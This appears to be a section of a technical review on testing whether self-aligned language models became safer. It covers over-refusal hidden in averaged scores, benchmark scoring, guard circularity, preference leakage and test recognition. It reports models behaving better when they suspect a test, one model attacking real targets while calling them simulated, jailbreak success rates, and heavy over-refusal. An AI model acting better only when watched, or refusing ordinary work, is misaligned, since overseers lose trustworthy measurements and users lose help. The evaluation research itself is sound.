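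The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt generalised poorly, and they had to try many datasets before they found one that did better. They showed that a few million well-chosen tokens can change behaviour in situations that look quite different from the training data. But Lindsey had seen newer and more capable models in actual use, where situations are much more varied than three honeypots and an automated audit, so Lindsey's view is the better guide to what a developer should expect by default. The advice dialogues are still worth copying because they are cheap to produce, but a good result on one family of scenarios is a reason to test the student on others.

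## Testing whether the student has become safer

A lower rate of harmful replies is weak evidence that self-alignment worked. The student may simply refuse more of everything, or the judge may miss the same faults that the training filter missed. Someone assessing such a claim can ask four questions:

1. Did the developer measure harmful replies, over-refusal, general ability and conduct in unfamiliar situations, all on the same student?
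2. Did a judge that had no part in making the training data grade the replies?
3. Does the comparison model differ from the student only in the respect that the claim is about?
4. Could the student have recognised the tests?

### Four measurements on one student

Suppose a developer trains three students from the same model and gets these invented results:

| | Original model | Student A | Student B | Student C |
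|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to harmful requests | 40% | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 3% | 100% | 5% | 6% |
| Correct answers on ability tests | 60% | 0% | 59% | 58% |
| Misconduct in unfamiliar situations | 20% | 0% | 19% | 7% |

Student A refuses everything, so it scores perfectly on harmful replies but is useless. Student B has learned to refuse the kind of request it saw in training, but on other requests it misbehaves almost as often as the original model. Student C is the best of the three, although it scores worst on harmful replies.

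Averaging harm and over-refusal scores can still reward a model for refusing too much. The safety average that Lee and colleagues use for ThinkSafe combines three tests of harm with one of over-refusal, and lower is better. A student that refused everything would score 25%, much better than the untrained Qwen3-0.6B's 48.2%. DirectRefusal, one of their comparison methods, trains a model to refuse without reasoning. It cut Qwen3-0.6B's harmful replies on one test from 66.5% to 11.8%, but the model then refused 83.6% of harmless prompts. Its safety average still improved to 43.9%. The combined score in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the paper on OPSA, has the same weakness. A model that refused everything would get 60 out of 100, slightly more than the untrained Qwen3-0.6B.

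Safety and general ability also have to be measured on the same student. Wang and colleagues found that the source of preference data made little difference to general ability, but they measured ability on students trained with everyday prompts and attack success rates on students trained with safety prompts. The ability scores therefore don't show whether the safest students kept their abilities.

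Developers leave out tests of the student's behavior in unfamiliar situations more often than any other kind. Lee and colleagues tested only single requests. The OPSA paper added jailbreaks, but neither study tested a student that was using tools or handling someone's email. An easy first step is to leave one kind of harm out of the training data and test the student on it, with honeypot evaluations as a more demanding test.

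### What the benchmarks count

Four public test sets appear in much of this work. Their designers intended them to be scored in different ways:

| Test set | Prompts | Original scoring |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 harmful text requests | A trained classifier decides whether the reply does what the request asks |
| StrongREJECT | 313 forbidden requests | A judge checks for refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is |
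| WildJailbreak | 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless lookalikes | A guard model labels harm and refusal |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones | Each reply counts as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal |

StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero. Any other reply gets

$$\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

where $s$ and $c$ are the ratings from 1 to 5 for being specific and convincing. If a model agrees to explain how to build a weapon but gives vague, invented steps, both ratings might be 2 and the score 0.25. A yes-or-no classifier could count the same reply as a full success for the attacker.

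Researchers often keep a benchmark's prompts but replace its scoring method. The ThinkSafe and OPSA papers both use Llama-Guard-3, a guard model from Meta, to score all three tests of harm. Their StrongREJECT percentages are therefore the share of replies that the guard model classifies as unsafe. This scoring may make a small, incompetent student look more dangerous than it is.

Results also differ between papers that use the same test and the same guard. For the original Qwen3-0.6B on HarmBench, Lee and colleagues report 68.4% harmful replies, while *Reducing the Safety Tax* reports 83.2%. They probably used different selections of prompts. A developer should therefore always retest the original model instead of taking its score from another paper.

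Each test set has its own faults. A quarter of HarmBench's text requests ask for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, which has little to do with danger. WildJailbreak is too close to the training data for ThinkSafe and OPSA, because both take their prompts from SafeChain, which drew on WildJailbreak. XSTest's prompts are short and simple, so they can miss over-refusal that longer prompts reveal. In the OPSA paper, the ThinkSafe version of Qwen3-0.6B refused 5.1% of XSTest's safe prompts but 24.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless ones.

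By 2026, some of the tests had also become too easy for larger students. After ThinkSafe training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.3% on StrongREJECT, or one reply out of 313, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. All four sets have been public since at least 2024, and newer models may have trained on them.

A student with a low average attack success rate can still be unsafe against a persistent attacker. The OPSA paper tried each of 113 human-written jailbreak templates three times on each of 159 harmful requests. For Qwen3-8B, the average success rate was 1.4% with ThinkSafe and 0.7% with OPSA. But at least one of the 339 attempts succeeded for 90.6% of the requests with ThinkSafe and 61.6% with OPSA.

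### When one guard filters and grades

In the earlier example of a guard that misses one unsafe reply in ten, 4.3% of the training replies left after filtering were unsafe. A student that imitated those replies perfectly would give unsafe replies 4.3% of the time. The same guard would classify none of them as unsafe, because it had already accepted all of the replies the student learned to imitate. A guard that misses different kinds of unsafe replies would catch some of them.

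ThinkSafe used Llama-Guard-3 both to filter the training replies and to grade the student on all three tests of harm, though it used a different guard, WildGuard, to measure over-refusal. Lee and colleagues repeated the training with WildGuard as the filter, and the safety average changed by less than one point for each of the seven students in the comparison.

This is fairly reassuring, because if students had been learning from the filtered data to produce harms that Llama-Guard misses, changing the filter should have raised the rate Llama-Guard measured. The filter also had little influence, since it removed only 4.8% of Qwen3-0.6B's replies to harmful prompts and 0.2% of Qwen3-8B's. But Llama-Guard graded the replies in both cases, so any kind of harm it doesn't detect is missing from both sets of results. Regrading the saved replies with WildGuard would have been a simple further check.

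OPSA doesn't train on filtered replies, but Llama-Guard still affects it through the choice of instruction. The researchers used the guard to measure each candidate instruction's teacher flip rate, apparently on HarmBench prompts, and HarmBench was also one of the final tests. They chose among only 30 instructions, so the advantage this gave OPSA is probably small. They acknowledge that their results on harm depend on Llama-Guard and may share its faults.

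The jailbreak tests used HarmBench's own classifier instead. OPSA had a lower average attack success rate than ThinkSafe in 13 of 20 comparisons, a less consistent lead than on the ordinary tests. The attacks were also harder, so the change of judge may not be why the lead was less consistent.

### Preference leakage

A judge may favour a student that learned from a model related to the judge, even if the judge had no part in preparing the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*, using three models as both teachers and judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a pretrained student on each set of answers, then had the judges compare the copies' replies on two tests of general helpfulness.

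Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The leakage score for two models is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right]$$

If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 62% and the other judge gives that student 38%, the score is 24%. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%, so the choice of judge could reverse the result.

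The effect didn't appear for every pair of judges. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4%, but GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1%. The pattern was the same for a larger Qwen student, and every large score involved Gemini. Part of the effect may therefore be a difference in preference between Gemini and the other two. The score measures disagreement between judges, so it doesn't identify which judge is wrong.

Leakage became weaker as the judge and teacher became less closely related:

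| Judge's relation to the teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The smallest students in each family showed the most leakage, which matters here because students are often small. Li and colleagues also report much less leakage with DPO (5.2%) than with SFT, but the teachers in the DPO experiment only ranked replies that other models had written. Students had less of the teacher's style to copy, so the lower figure doesn't show that DPO itself is safer.

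Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges recognised their own students only about as well as chance, so asking a judge whether it is biased won't help. The best remedy tested, correcting the judge's scores with a separate set of human-labelled comparisons, reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

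Later studies disagree about how strongly judges favour related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges each ranked eight answers to medical questions and placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) accounted for human preferences and the views of unrelated judges, and still found favouritism in most pairs of judge and related model. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found advantages of only 2.6 and 3.8 points in win rate. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which also compared judges with human raters, found no significant family preference.

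*Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that some apparent favouritism may reflect better answers, so comparison with human ratings is important. These studies mostly concern judges that grade a related model's own answers. Li and colleagues studied judges that grade the related model's students, but they tested helpfulness. They found less leakage on questions with definite answers, so leakage may affect judgements about clear harm less than judgements about whether a refusal is tactful.

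Leakage probably doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' main result, even though GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the teachers. Favouritism would have made GPT-4o's students look safer, but they were among the least safe.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Comparisons between methods should use the same prompts and the same amount of data. The methods compared with ThinkSafe used between 400 and 40,000 training examples, because Lee and colleagues kept each method's original settings. SafePath, which adds a short safety reminder to the start of the model's reasoning, used the fewest. On Qwen3-8B, its safety average was 20.7% with its own 400 examples and 11.5% with ThinkSafe's prompts, compared with 4.5% for ThinkSafe. More than half of the original gap therefore came from the data rather than the method.

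A claim that synthetic data can replace human work also needs a human baseline. Saha and colleagues compared Self-MOA with training on human-labelled data, and Wang and colleagues included human-labelled pairs. In both studies, people had only chosen between replies written by models. Replies written by people would be expensive to collect, but even a few hundred would show whether the synthetic ones lack something.

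The number of test prompts limits how small a difference the test can detect. If a student gives harmful replies to a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 14% harmful replies, this is 6.8 points for 100 prompts and 2.2 points for 1,000. The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts. Retraining the student with a different random seed can also change the result. The OPSA paper averaged three rounds of test replies but trained with a single seed, so it can't show how much of a small gain would remain after retraining. Three training runs with different seeds are a reasonable minimum.

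The researchers also chose the stage of training with the best safety score on the test sets, then reported that score. Picking the best of several noisy scores makes the reported score a little too high. It would be better to choose the stage using a separate set of prompts and use the test sets only for the final score.

Saha and colleagues provide the best example of checking the judges. They used different models to score replies in training and in testing. Four experienced annotators then rated replies to 30 prompts for each student. On average they rated Self-MOA's replies 7.9% safer than those of the human-labelled baseline, but this average is misleading:

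| Safety rating, out of 5 | Gemma-2 | Gemma-3 | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-MOA | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.83 | 3.67 |
| Human-labelled baseline | 2.13 | 3.67 | 3.37 | 3.80 |

Self-MOA was safer for only two of the four students, and without Gemma-2 the averages are almost equal. Thirty prompts are too few to settle this, and only one person rated each reply, so the ratings can't show how often annotators would disagree. Still, reading this small sample gave more reason for doubt than the automatic scores did. A developer could have two people read a few hundred replies, including every one on which two automatic judges disagree, without telling them which student wrote each reply.

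### Students that recognise tests

A model may behave well because it has noticed it is being tested. Suppose a student suspects a test in 90% of runs and misbehaves in 1% of those and 20% of the rest. The measured rate is 2.9%, while the rate in real use could be close to 20%.

Capable models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models transcripts of both. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Current models are much stronger and may well be better at it.

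Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less likely and couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

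Self-alignment may make this problem worse, because models write both the training prompts and many of the tests. A student could learn to behave well in text with the tidy style of a model-written scenario without behaving as well elsewhere. When Anthropic trained on test-like cases, test results improved much more than conduct elsewhere. Mistaking real situations for simulated ones is also dangerous, as when a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated.

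A developer can compare runs in which the student's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, though a student may recognise a test without saying so. The developer can also add realistic clutter to the same scenario, such as unrelated emails and unfinished files, and see whether misconduct rises. Tests built from real conversations, with private details removed, are harder to recognise than invented ones.

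### Comparisons that are still missing

No study in this field has properly compared training on a larger teacher's replies with training on the student's own across many sizes of student. Lee and colleagues came closest by giving their refusal instruction to larger models from the same family, but they did so for only two students, with 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reported the gain in reasoning divided by the gain in safety, which can obscure which method is better. A teacher that adds two points of reasoning and ten of safety has a ratio of 0.2, lower than the ratio of 1 for a teacher that adds only one point to each.

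Other comparisons, such as the one between SafeChain and ThinkSafe, change more than the teacher. Lee and colleagues identify SafeChain's teacher as DeepSeek-R1, but the OPSA paper identifies it as a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues kept the prompts the same, but they tested only DPO and only students with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

A better experiment would take the four smallest Qwen3 models that Lee and colleagues used, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and train each separately on its own replies and on those of each larger model in the set. All the teachers would get the same prompts and instruction. That makes ten pairings, or 30 runs with three seeds each, and 60 runs to cover both SFT and DPO. For the smallest model, ThinkSafe took about three hours on two GPUs, including generating the data, so a university group could probably run much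 of this.

Preference leakage in safety training also needs a direct test. Researchers could filter the same replies with three different guards, train a student on each filtered set, and grade every student with all three guards. People would also label a sample of the students' replies. If each guard's grades showed less harm from the student trained on its filtered set than the human labels did, earlier results that relied on a single guard would need regrading.
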